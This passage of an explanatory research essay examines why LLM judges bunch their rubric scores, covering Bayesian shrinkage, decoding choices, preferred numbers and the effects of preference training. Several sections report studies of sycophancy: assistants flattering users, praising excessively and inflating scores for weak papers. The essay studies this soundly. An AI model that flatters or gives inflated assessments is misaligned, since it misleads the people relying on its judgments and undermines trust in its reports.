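Shrinkage reduces the judge's typical error from 1.2 points to 0.67, although a judge that reported its raw impressions would give an 8 only 27% of the time. Shrinkage also keeps the outputs in the same order. The ties come from rounding, which gives the same score to 58% of pairs of best guesses, compared with 33% of pairs of true qualities.

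All of this comes from a model with made-up values of m, s and t. Nobody has estimated these values for Easton's judge. A broad anchor can also produce nearly the same scores. If the anchor for 8 covered every quality from 7 to 9, a judge with perfect perception would give 79% of outputs an 8.

Some of the noise also comes from judges disagreeing about particular essays in ways that persist over repeated scoring. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, this disagreement made up 14.3% of the total variance, and variation between repeated scores by the same judge made up another 7.8%. Averaging several scores from one judge reduces only the variation between its repeated scores, so it wouldn't remove the reason to shrink scores.

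Researchers could test the model by changing one quantity at a time. Hiding or blurring part of each output should raise t and bring the scores closer together. Giving the judge good evidence of a different average should change m and move the scores in the same direction.

Psychologists have studied the pull towards the average in simpler judgments since at least Hollingworth's *Central Tendency of Judgment* (1910). People who estimate a series of lengths or durations tend to overestimate the short ones and underestimate the long ones. Enke, Gershman and colleagues (2021) found that people's confidence strongly predicted the size of this pull, including when the experimenters varied the noise themselves. They consider the results consistent with the Bayesian explanation, but not proof of it.

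In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine LLMs similar tasks, such as estimating the ratio of two line lengths, and fitted the formula above to their answers. They blurred the images or added a longer history of earlier trials, and checked whether the models gave more weight to the average. More accurate models generally adapted more consistently in the predicted direction. When the prompt included a misleading range for earlier values, the models' errors grew, which suggests that their estimates moved towards that range.

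These experiments are decent evidence that LLMs can behave like the uncertain rater in the derivation, but weaker evidence that LLM judges do. The models saw their earlier trials and could work out an average from them. A judge that scores each output in a fresh prompt can't do this, so any average it uses must come from somewhere else. Some of the prompts also told the models to behave like a Bayesian observer, so a shift in those runs may only show that the models followed the instruction.

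### Does the explanation fit the ELLIPSE essays?

Essays with two human raters allow a more direct check. Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania wrote *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* mainly to test whether cheap classifiers could replace LLM judges. DARPA and IARPA, the US military and intelligence research agencies, funded the work. Rao and Callison-Burch say they have no incentive from the companies whose classifiers they tested or from those companies' competitors.

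In September 2026 they had three LLM judges score 258 essays from ELLIPSE, a collection written by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The judges scored six traits from 1 to 5. Two trained raters had already scored every essay, and the reference label was their average, with halves rounded up. These are the slopes of the judges' scores on the labels, next to the slope of one human rater's scores on the other's:

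| Trait | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Human rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohesion | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Syntax | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Vocabulary | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Phraseology | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Grammar | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Conventions | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Shrinkage predicts slopes below 1, and all the judges' slopes are below 1. The human slopes are too, because rating errors also lower slopes. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the comparison also favors the judges. The judges are compared with the average of two ratings, which contains less error than the single ratings used in the human comparison. If the raters' errors are independent, a third rater as reliable as the first two would have a slope of about 0.67 against their average (slightly less after rounding). By that standard,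 all three judges compress the scale on every trait, including syntax.

Shrinkage is worse at explaining why the scores are so low. It leaves the average unchanged if the judge has the right m, yet Gemini scored 0.54 levels below the raters' unrounded averages, DeepSeek 0.93 and Luna 1.04. A wrong m could cause this, but if a judge's idea of average came from writing in general, most of which is more fluent than learners' essays, I would expect it to pull the scores up.

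Rao and Callison-Burch instead suggest that human raters learn a "population norm" in training, which changes how they read an anchor such as "some errors". This norm is much like the allowances for learners that Kucia and colleagues proposed. The LLM judges had only the anchors and a sentence that equated level 5 with native-like facility. For one essay, both human raters put grammar at level 2 and all three LLM judges put it at level 1. Gemini's explanation cited errors in almost every clause, which fits the level 1 anchor, "Errors in grammar and usage throughout."

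The differences between traits partly support this. Grammar's anchors differ mainly in words such as "many", "some" and "minimal", and the judges averaged 0.99 to 1.95 levels below the labels. Cohesion's anchors mention features that a reader can look for, such as transitional words, and the judges averaged only 0.52 to 0.62 levels below. But the slopes were similar, averaging 0.34 for cohesion and 0.32 for grammar, so the more concrete anchors went with scores closer to the labels but hardly any more spread. This is weak evidence at most, because there are only six traits and they differ in other ways too.

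Scores on two collections of chat replies can also be compared, because the judges used the same anchors for how engaging a reply was. On PersonaChat, human raters gave the top of three levels in 59.4% of ratings, and the LLM judges and one of the classifiers averaged 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the labels. On Topical-Chat, raters gave the top level in 34.7% of ratings, and the shortfall was at most 0.31 levels. The raters may have adjusted their standards to the replies in each collection, which a judge that sees one reply at a time can't do. Alternatively, the judges may have given the top level more readily on Topical-Chat because its anchor mentions interesting facts and the replies there draw on supplied facts.

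The population-norm explanation doesn't easily account for the Decider, a classifier built on a Qwen model, which evidently can score like the raters without being given the norm. It received the same anchors and no example essays. In one version, it matched the ELLIPSE labels exactly on 51.0% of ratings, about as often as one human rater matched the other (51.4%), while Luna matched them on 14.1%. ELLIPSE isn't on the Decider's published list of training data, and the model's success remains unexplained.

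Rao and Callison-Burch developed their explanation after seeing the errors and call it exploratory. They also consider a reluctance to give top scores, overly literal reading, and habits the judges share from training, but conclude that their data can't separate these explanations. They propose adding example essays for each level, removing the reference to native-like writing, and giving the same anchors to untrained people. The last would be especially informative because if untrained people also scored the essays low, the fault would probably lie with the rubric's text rather than the models.

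Shrinkage also can't explain the reversal of compression that Sunkavalli found on one set of English essays. In this model k can't exceed 1, so noise can't produce a reversal. Something else must at least outweigh shrinkage on some tasks.

### Where would a judge's average come from?

A judge that scores outputs separately would have to learn its m in training, possibly from human ratings. In *AIs favourite number*, sackfield notes that product reviews cluster around 4 stars out of 5 and reports that an LLM's scores for 100 random code snippets clustered around 7 out of 10. The post is weak evidence that judges learn m from human ratings, because it doesn't name the model and the snippets had no human scores.

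Peer review allows a better check because the human scores are available. In *PRAIB* (2026), human reviewers mostly gave ratings between 3 and 6, while LLM reviewers gave many 7s and 8s. The models could have learned to avoid extreme scores from human reviewers, who gave fewer than 3% of their ratings at 1–2 or 9–10, but that would not explain the higher ratings. In *GUIDE* (2025), GPT-4o-mini's ratings also averaged higher than human ratings (6.40 versus 5.13) and varied less (a standard deviation of 0.32 versus 1.21). Shrinkage towards the human average could explain the narrower spread, but not the higher mean.

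General-purpose models therefore don't seem to use the reviewers' average as their m. They may have learned a higher m from other kinds of ratings, or preference training may have raised it. OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned on real reviews, came closest to the human score distribution in *PRAIB*, so a model can learn a field's scoring habits when its training includes them.

Shrinkage also predicts far fewer ties on fine scales than judges produce. If every number in the worked example is multiplied by ten, so that scores run up to 100, only about 9% of the best guesses round to 80 and about 6% of pairs tie. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 gave both replies the same score in 66.5% of pairs. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt, which makes ties more likely, but GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores on the 0–100 scale, and uncertainty about quality gives a judge no reason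 to avoid the other 80 or so.

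## How does the way a model produces a number add to bunching?

GPT-5 may have left most of the 0–100 scale unused because of how models produce numbers as well as how it assesses quality. A model assigns some probability to every possible score, but the usual procedure keeps only one score and discards the probabilities. Models are also much more likely to write some numbers than others.

### From probabilities to a score

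An LLM writes text in pieces called tokens. Before writing each one, it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next, and a higher logit means a higher probability. When the next token should be a score, *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) uses a standard formula to turn the logits z of the valid scores into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all valid scores, so the probabilities add up to 1. (A score such as 7.2 usually takes several tokens, and its probability is then the product of theirs.)

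Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two outputs:

| Output | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.8 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.2 |

The judge leans towards B, but under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, both outputs get an 8. The alternative is sampling, which draws a score at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is: the software divides every logit by the temperature first, so a high temperature evens out the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. If the judge scores A and B once each, the possible results are:

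| Method | Tie | B higher | A higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 42% | 45% | 13% |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 35% | 43% | 22% |

Sampling breaks more than half of the ties but also reverses the order of some pairs. Raising the temperature to 2 breaks a few more ties, but B then comes out ahead slightly less often.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *TrustJudge*. In the proof, a judge splits its probability between two different scores, s and a, giving a the probability ε₁ for one output and ε₂ for another. If ε₁ and ε₂ differ and both are below ½, s is the most likely score for both outputs, but their means, s + ε₁(a − s) and s + ε₂(a − s), differ. With s = 8, a = 9 and ε of 0.1 and 0.4, the most likely score is 8 for both outputs, but the means are 8.1 and 8.4.

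The theorem shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show that they are common. Its proof uses distributions with different entropies (entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread), but the entropies don't have to differ. A and B have the same entropy because they are mirror images. The mean also loses information, since an even split between 7 and 9 has the same mean as putting all the probability on 8.

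Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score the replies in 2,985 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. One reply in each pair was labelled as better. When the judges gave a score without an explanation, the most likely scores for the two replies tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On these tied pairs, the mean of the score distribution favoured the better reply 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the probabilities discarded by taking only the most likely score contained information about quality.

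Some developers keep the probabilities for this reason. For the training data of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Qwen model graded each of more than six million replies with a single digit from 1 to 5. The developers recorded the average of the five possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the digit the model wrote.

### Preferred numbers

Judges leave most of the numbers on a finer scale unused, so it breaks fewer of these ties than it could. On a 0–100 scale, the three judges in *The Format is the Filter* each used only 33 to 37 different scores. Multiples of five accounted for 74.7% of the scores from a Nemotron model, 95.9% from a Qwen model and 99.6% from a DeepSeek model.

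Older models did much the same. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate summaries from 1 to 100. Both gave 90 and 95 far more often than numbers like 92, and hardly used scores from 1 to 60. The preferred number isn't always high. In *CBEval* (2024), which included a test on 1,000 student essays, models also favoured multiples of five, and the most common grade was 65.

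A small preference is enough to produce this pattern on a fine scale. Suppose the probability of each number depends on how well it fits the output and on how readily the model writes that number in general. Let the fit follow a bell curve with standard deviation w around the judge's assessment x, and multiply the probability of every multiple of five by a factor f. Comparing the probabilities of 87 and its two round neighbours gives:

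- 87 is more likely than 85 only if x > 86 + (w² ln f)/2
- 87 is more likely than 90 only if x < 88.5 − (w² ln f)/3

A score of 87 can be the most likely one only if ln f is less than 3/w². If w is 4 points, a preference of about 21% for multiples of five is enough to keep 87 from ever being the most likely score, even when the judge's assessment is exactly 87. If w is 10 points, a 3% preference is enough. The same thresholds apply to 88, and lower ones apply to numbers right next to a multiple of five, such as 86. The effect is much smaller on a ten-point scale. If w is 1 point, a 3% preference for 8 widens the range of assessments that lead to an 8 by only 6%.

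Neighbouring numbers on a fine scale fit an output almost equally well, so a slight preference settles which one wins. Nobody has fitted this model of scoring to a real judge, but it predicts a result that Wang, Zhang and Choi observed. When they replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%, while ties between its mean scores, rounded to the nearest whole number, fell from 16% to 3%. The probabilities could separate most of the tied replies, but the most likely number often stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, the finer scale reduced both kinds of tie, from 35% to 24% for the most likely score and from 26% to 7% for the rounded mean.

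### Moving the ends of the scale

The cleanest evidence for preferred numbers comes from unusual scales. In a study from November 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 tasks from six benchmarks and then grade its own answers, changing only the range of permitted scores:

| Range | Most frequent score | Modal share | Position in the range |
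| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80% |

The first row has the largest modal share but is the weakest evidence of a problem. Four of the six benchmarks contain mathematics, science and programming tasks with checkable answers, and a correct answer deserves a 5. Some 5s may still be undeserved, especially since GPT-5-mini was grading its own work and may have missed its mistakes.

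Correct answers can't explain the 7.0s in the last row. A perfect answer on that scale should get 7.2, and these same answers had mostly earned full marks out of 5. GPT-5-mini was evidently biased toward the number 7.0 itself. Scores on a 6.0–7.0 scale support this, because 7.0 is full marks there and the bias does little harm. On that scale, an average of 16.0% of scores differed from the same judge's scores on a 0–100 scale by more than a tenth of the range, compared with 81.5% on the 6.2–7.2 scale.

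The 4.6s are harder to explain because 4.6 isn't a round number, and a general tendency to avoid full marks doesn't fit the 5s in the first row. GPT-5-mini may have been partly using a familiar five-point scale, on which 4.6 is a very good score, but the experiment doesn't test this.

GPT-5-mini may not have taken into account that 7.2, the maximum, was a permitted score. Kim and colleagues tried listing every permitted score in the prompt and, separately, telling the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. On AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems, 52.5% of answers got 7.2 with the list and 70.0% with the instruction. On Arena-Hard, which consists of difficult open-ended requests, only 3.0% did with the list and 24.2% with the instruction, although the same answers had averaged 97.4% of full marks on the 0–5 scale. The preference for scores below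 7.2 therefore mostly disappeared when the judge could check answers against a clear standard of correctness, but largely remained when it had to decide what counts as excellent.

The language of the judge's prompt also mattered. On a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, GPT-5-mini gave English answers the maximum score 33.9% of the time when the prompt was in English, 14.3% when it was in Chinese and 38.7% when it was in Japanese. Kim and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. One possible explanation is that 7 and 7.0 appear far more often than 7.2 in the models' training text.

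The choice among more familiar scales also affects how closely judges agree with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found that agreement was highest when judges scored from 0 to 5 and lowest when they scored from 0 to 10.

### A preferred number or a preferred level?

Judges also favour particular scores on short scales, but this may have little to do with the digits. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five judges the same replies from two human-scored collections and a rubric describing five levels. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the replies a 5. Mistral-Small gave 4s more often than the human raters did, and GPT-4o also favoured 4. Because every judge scored the same replies, differences in the replies can't explain why the judges favoured different scores.

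Li and colleagues then replaced the digits with letters from E to A, or with Roman numerals from i to v. If a judge's scores bunched at 4 only because it tended to produce that digit, the new labels should have removed the bunching. GPT-4o changed 18% of its scores on one collection with letters and 17% with Roman numerals, but the overall shape of its score distribution remained much the same. The same was true of every other judge except Qwen3-8B, the smallest. GPT-4o therefore seems to favour the second-highest level, whatever its label.

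Favouring a score for its description is a different problem from favouring 7.0 or multiples of five. If a judge favours the description "good, with minor flaws", changing the score labels won't help, and the cause may be the anchors or the judge's standards. If it favours 85 over 84 and 86, the anchors are probably not the cause, because rubrics rarely define the differences between those three scores.

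### Reasons before the score

Many prompts ask the judge to explain its assessment before it gives a score. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured what this does to the probabilities. For each reply, they took the standard deviation of the judge's score distribution, with and without a written explanation first. Here are the results for two judges, converted to points on the 1–9 scale. Accuracy is for the most likely score, with half credit for ties:

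| Judge and test set | Spread with reasons | Spread without | Accuracy with reasons | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.31 | 0.82 | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.33 | 0.93 | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.48 | 0.81 | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.54 | 0.74 | 74.9% | 71.9% |

Writing reasons first narrowed the distribution in every case, and for GPT-4o by more than 60%. This is what one would expect if the score follows from the explanation. Before the judge writes anything, its probability for a score k is an average over all the explanations r that it might write:

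P(k) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(k given r)

Once the judge has written an explanation, its score probabilities reflect only that explanation, not the others it could have written. Suppose half of the possible explanations lead to a 7 and half to a 9. After any one explanation, the judge puts nearly all the probability on one score, but a second run could easily produce the other. Wang, Zhang and Choi used greedy decoding for the explanations, so their figures measure the uncertainty left after a single explanation, not the variation between explanations.

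Narrower distributions didn't consistently make the reported scores worse. GPT-4o ranked replies slightly better when it gave reasons, and Llama's results were mixed. Two other small judges did worse with reasons on both test sets. The paper's conclusion that reasoning often hurts is based mainly on mean scores, where leaving out the reasons gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons, plausibly because a mean adds little information when nearly all the probability is on one number. The experiment used only one prompt for each setting, and the judge models are now old.

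Another reason not to simply drop the explanation is that many judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave less consistent verdicts when they had to answer without one. On the harder comparisons, consistency fell most for weaker models, while a few of the strongest stayed about as consistent or improved slightly.

The kind of training may also affect bunching. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict how people would split over questions such as whether a post is hateful. Step-by-step reasoning generally helped models with ordinary preference training. Models trained to reason on problems with a single verifiable answer did worse than their ordinary counterparts where people disagreed most. Such training may teach a model to commit to one answer, but the study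 didn't test grading or measure bunching.

### Certainty about one output and sameness across outputs

A judge's confidence in each score doesn't determine whether its scores bunch across essays. A judge could put nearly all its probability on 3 for one essay and on 9 for the next, and its scores would still spread over the whole scale. Another could split its probability among 7, 8 and 9 on every essay, with 8 always the most likely, and its scores would bunch at 8 if it reported the most likely score each time.

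Real judges' scores can bunch across replies even when their repeated scores for the same reply vary. Girrbach and colleagues compared each judge's ten scores for the same reply and found that even the most stable judges gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time. The same judges gave good and bad replies similar average scores.

The variance of sampled scores separates the two effects:

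total variance = average variance within each output + variance of the outputs' means

Only the second term reflects differences between outputs. For A and B in the earlier example, it is 0.04 out of a total of 0.40, or 10%. Doubling the temperature makes the scores vary more but separates the outputs less. The total rises to 0.53, while the second term falls to 0.02, about 4% of the total.

Raising the temperature may not add much variety. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model sampled at temperature 1 gave nearly the same ability rating each time, because it put almost all its probability on one response. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) raised the temperature for models rating how likely a statement was. The models often began producing endless random tokens before their ratings became as varied as people's.

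*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) also found that models concentrated their ratings on a few points of a 1–6 scale, though with some personas, two of the models matched or exceeded human variety for friendly feelings. These studies compared variation in the models' ratings with variation among people. A model that imitates survey respondents should reproduce that human variation, but a judge's repeated scores for the same item don't need to vary as much as different people's ratings do.

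Preference training is one plausible source of narrow distributions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) remarked in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning typically have much narrower output distributions. They were describing text in general and didn't study rubric scores.

More recent measurements agree but vary a lot between models. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the average entropy of a model's next-token probabilities fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after it learned to follow instructions, and to 0.776 after preference training. In the same paper, when models were sampled ten times on each of a set of factual questions, all ten answers meant the same thing on 28.5% of questions for a Qwen model, 5.5% for a Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model.

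But narrowing need not cause bunching. Bai and colleagues noticed that on one test of gender bias, their large preference-trained models behaved much like ordinary language models at a lower temperature. If preference training affected scores only as a lower temperature does, a judge that always reports its most likely score would bunch as much as before, because temperature never changes which score is most likely. A judge that samples its scores would produce more ties. In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of a tie between A and B from 42% to 62%. Preference training would increase bunching in a judge that reports its most likely score only if it changed which score is most likely for some outputs.

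*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that base models, at the sizes it tested, couldn't carry out a rubric judgement at all. This makes a base model's scores hard to compare with those of its instruction-tuned version, because any difference could simply reflect that only the tuned version had learned to grade.

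## Does preference training make models generous reviewers?

Easton explains his run of 8s by saying that RLHF rewards helpful reviewing over harsh reviewing. This is a claim about which reviews win during training, and it needs several things to be true at once:

| Step | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| People who compare two reviews tend to prefer the more supportive one | Fairly good for replies that agree with a user's beliefs, only indirect for praise |
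| The reward model gives supportive reviews a higher reward | Follows if people do prefer them; measured for agreement |
| Training makes supportive reviews more common | Some measurements, for feedback as well as agreement |
| The habit carries over to scores that no author will read | Mixed: judges are generous on some tasks and harsh on others |
| The generous scores bunch at one value | Doesn't follow from generosity alone |

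### From a comparison to a habit

A reward model gives each reply a number r and predicts people's choices between two replies with

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose people choose the warmer of two reviews 56% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to rate warm reviews higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Training then pushes the language model towards replies with a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard solution to this problem, in which the probability of a reply y after training is proportional to

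π₀(y) × exp(β r(y))

Here π₀(y) is the reply's probability before training, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the model wrote warm reviews half of the time before training, it writes them 56% of the time afterward with β = 1, 77% with β = 5 and 92% with β = 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore make warm reviews much more common when the penalty is weak.

The same formula shows why generosity needn't lead to bunching. Suppose that before training, the model's score for an output follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation w, and that each extra point on the score earns an extra reward b. Multiplying the curve by exp(βbk) for each score k gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean at μ + βbw². If w is the same for every output, all the scores rise by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. Scores would bunch only at 10, the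 top of the scale. A cluster at 8 needs another cause, such as a reward that raises scores for weak work more than for strong work, or one that discourages 10s.

### Do people reward praise?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the best-known experiment on sycophantic feedback, Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original.

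The assistants frequently gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. The text was the same each time, so the assistants were responding to what they knew about the user. But the experiment measured only changes from the original comment, so it can't show whether that comment was already too kind. This limitation matters for LLM judges because a typical judge prompt doesn't name an author. If models were generous only when they knew the author was present, that generosity wouldn't inflate an automated judge's scores.

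Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data with 23 features, then used the labels in a regression to predict which reply people had preferred. All else equal, a single feature changed the probability by up to about 6 percentage points, hence the 56% in the example. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. But raters also favoured truthful replies, and agreeing with someone's beliefs is different from praising their draft.

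In another test, crowd workers chose between a reply that persuasively agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to recognise. Something similar could happen with reviews, since a rater can't tell that a review is too generous without judging the work itself.

The training itself had mixed effects. Claude 2's feedback became more biased towards what the user liked during reinforcement learning, but it was already biased at the start. When Sharma and colleagues instead sampled up to 32 replies from another model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model rated highest, two other kinds of sycophancy became less common.

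Shapira and colleagues found a similar split in newer reward models. For each of many questions in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions, while correction was favoured on most. Choosing the highest-rated of several replies increased agreement on the questions where agreement earned more and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

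They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share the misconception. A writer choosing between two reviews of their own draft would be an obvious case, but the researchers didn't test it.

Comparing models released at different stages of training shows more closely what preference training adds. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about everyday choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. When the user first said they had chosen that option, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in all but one model. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an openly documented model, this effect grew from 19 to 42 points with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that uses no separate reward model.

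In four openly documented training pipelines, the training after the base model also made models sensitive to how sure a user sounds. The base models agreed about as often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" as with the more tentative "maybe?". By the end of training, the models agreed with the tentative user 10 to 28 points more often.

Later training can instead make models agree less. In five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time, the newest models agreed less often when the user added "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question, whereas the oldest had agreed more or about as often. The result depended partly on how the neutral question was worded, and the same models still gave way when a user stated a preference. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a related 2025 finding that models were more sycophantic toward opinions stated in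 the first person than in the third. These results concern agreement, not how highly a model rates someone's work.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) directly measures excessive praise, defined as more praise than the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability warrant. Praise for solving a simple sum may be fine for a child but is excessive for an engineer. Excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

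The rate of excessive praise depended heavily on the subject. Sonnet praised excessively in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, where there is no single answer to check. Which praise counts as excessive is also partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58) and somewhat less with the researchers (0.45 on average). The measure also ignores praise that falls short of what the user deserves, so it can't show whether models are too generous on average.

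### Scores for scientific papers

Peer review is a reasonable place to check whether the habit of pleasing people carries over to scores. A model that reviews a paper for a study has no author to please, yet AI reviewers often score papers higher than people do. Newer comparisons show which papers get these higher scores.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, as reviewers of anonymised papers. Human reviewers had given clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear accepts 6.8. When the models were given only the text, their averages for every group were between 7.0 and 7.2. They overrated the clear rejections by more than 3.5 points and the clear accepts by less than 0.5. This pattern doesn't fit uniform generosity, which would have raised every group's average by the same amount.

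Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found much the same with GPT-4o, which gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. For papers with no sign of LLM writing, its scores averaged 1.62 points above the human scores in a sample of ICLR 2025 submissions, but only 0.71 points above among accepted papers. The prompt did not tell GPT-4o to be lenient or harsh.

Human reviewers who used an LLM to help write their reviews were also more lenient towards weak papers, though far less so. The researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a guide to its quality and compared the remaining reviews. Where the set-aside review gave a 3 or less, scores in reviews written with LLM help were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in the others. The gap nearly vanished for better papers. These reviewers had chosen to use an LLM, so they may have differed from the other reviewers in other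 ways.

GPT-4o became harsh when its job was to read a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, as senior researchers do for conferences. Given the human reviews of 230 papers, it accepted only 44, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted. A general habit of kindness can't explain why the same model inflated scores but turned down most of the papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean suggest that it may not know how people use the scale. For instance, an 8 is officially just an "accept", but reviewers think of it as a very good score. Not knowing such conventions could explain both results.

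Generosity also varies between developers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), a Gemini model was generally more favourable than people, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic were close to the human scores for rejected papers and accepted posters. The OpenAI and Anthropic models both gave comparatively low scores to papers chosen for talks, which are usually the most highly regarded. All three models used a narrower range of the scale than people did. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the gap between AI and human scores changes with the prompt and the research field, and that differences between fields remain after a correction to the overall level.

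Weak papers, then, usually gain a lot from LLM reviewers, while strong papers gain little or even lose. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports the same pattern, with AI scores mostly between 5 and 8 and less inflation for papers that people rated highly. Preference training could produce this if raters dislike a harsh verdict on weak work more than they enjoy a glowing verdict on good work. An uncertain judge could also produce it by guessing near an average that is too high. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Preference training doesn't make judges generous everywhere, though, since models that had also been through it were harsh on student essays and most job tasks.

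### One model before and after tuning

Testing a model before and after its tuning gives more direct evidence of the cause. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this as part of *SoundnessBench*, a study of whether models can spot a badly designed experiment before anyone runs it.

The researchers started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. ICLR reviewers score soundness, meaning how well a paper's methods support its claims, separately, so the researchers could set aside novelty and presentation. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely. They labeled papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more as strong and those with 2 or less as weak, and dropped the rest. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 research proposals, 458 weak and 641 strong.

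The reviewers had read the full papers, so some proposals might have received low labels because of problems that appeared only in the results. To check for this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, with one researcher per proposal.

Twelve models had to write a justification and then rate each proposal's soundness as high or low. With an ordinary prompt, they rated 91.8% of the strong proposals high on average, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. They rated about 84% of the full set high, while 58% had that label. On the 327 proposals with expert labels, they gave a high rating to 64.8% of those that the experts considered unsound, so the missing results can't account for most of the leniency.

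The models differed widely, with Llama-3.3-70B passing 98.0% of the weak proposals and GPT-5.4 only 35.4%. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 strong proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Its decisions evidently depended on the content of the plans, and its errors on weak proposals mostly involved subtler faults than this.

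The test of tuning used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with the same ordinary prompt for the base model and the instruction-tuned one:

| Version | Weak proposals caught | Strong proposals passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 19.0% (87 of 458) | 92.5% (593 of 641) |
| Instruction-tuned model | 19.2% (88 of 458) | 92.8% (595 of 641) |

(Ho and colleagues give only the percentages. The counts are the ones that match them on the full benchmark, with labels from the ICLR reviewers.)

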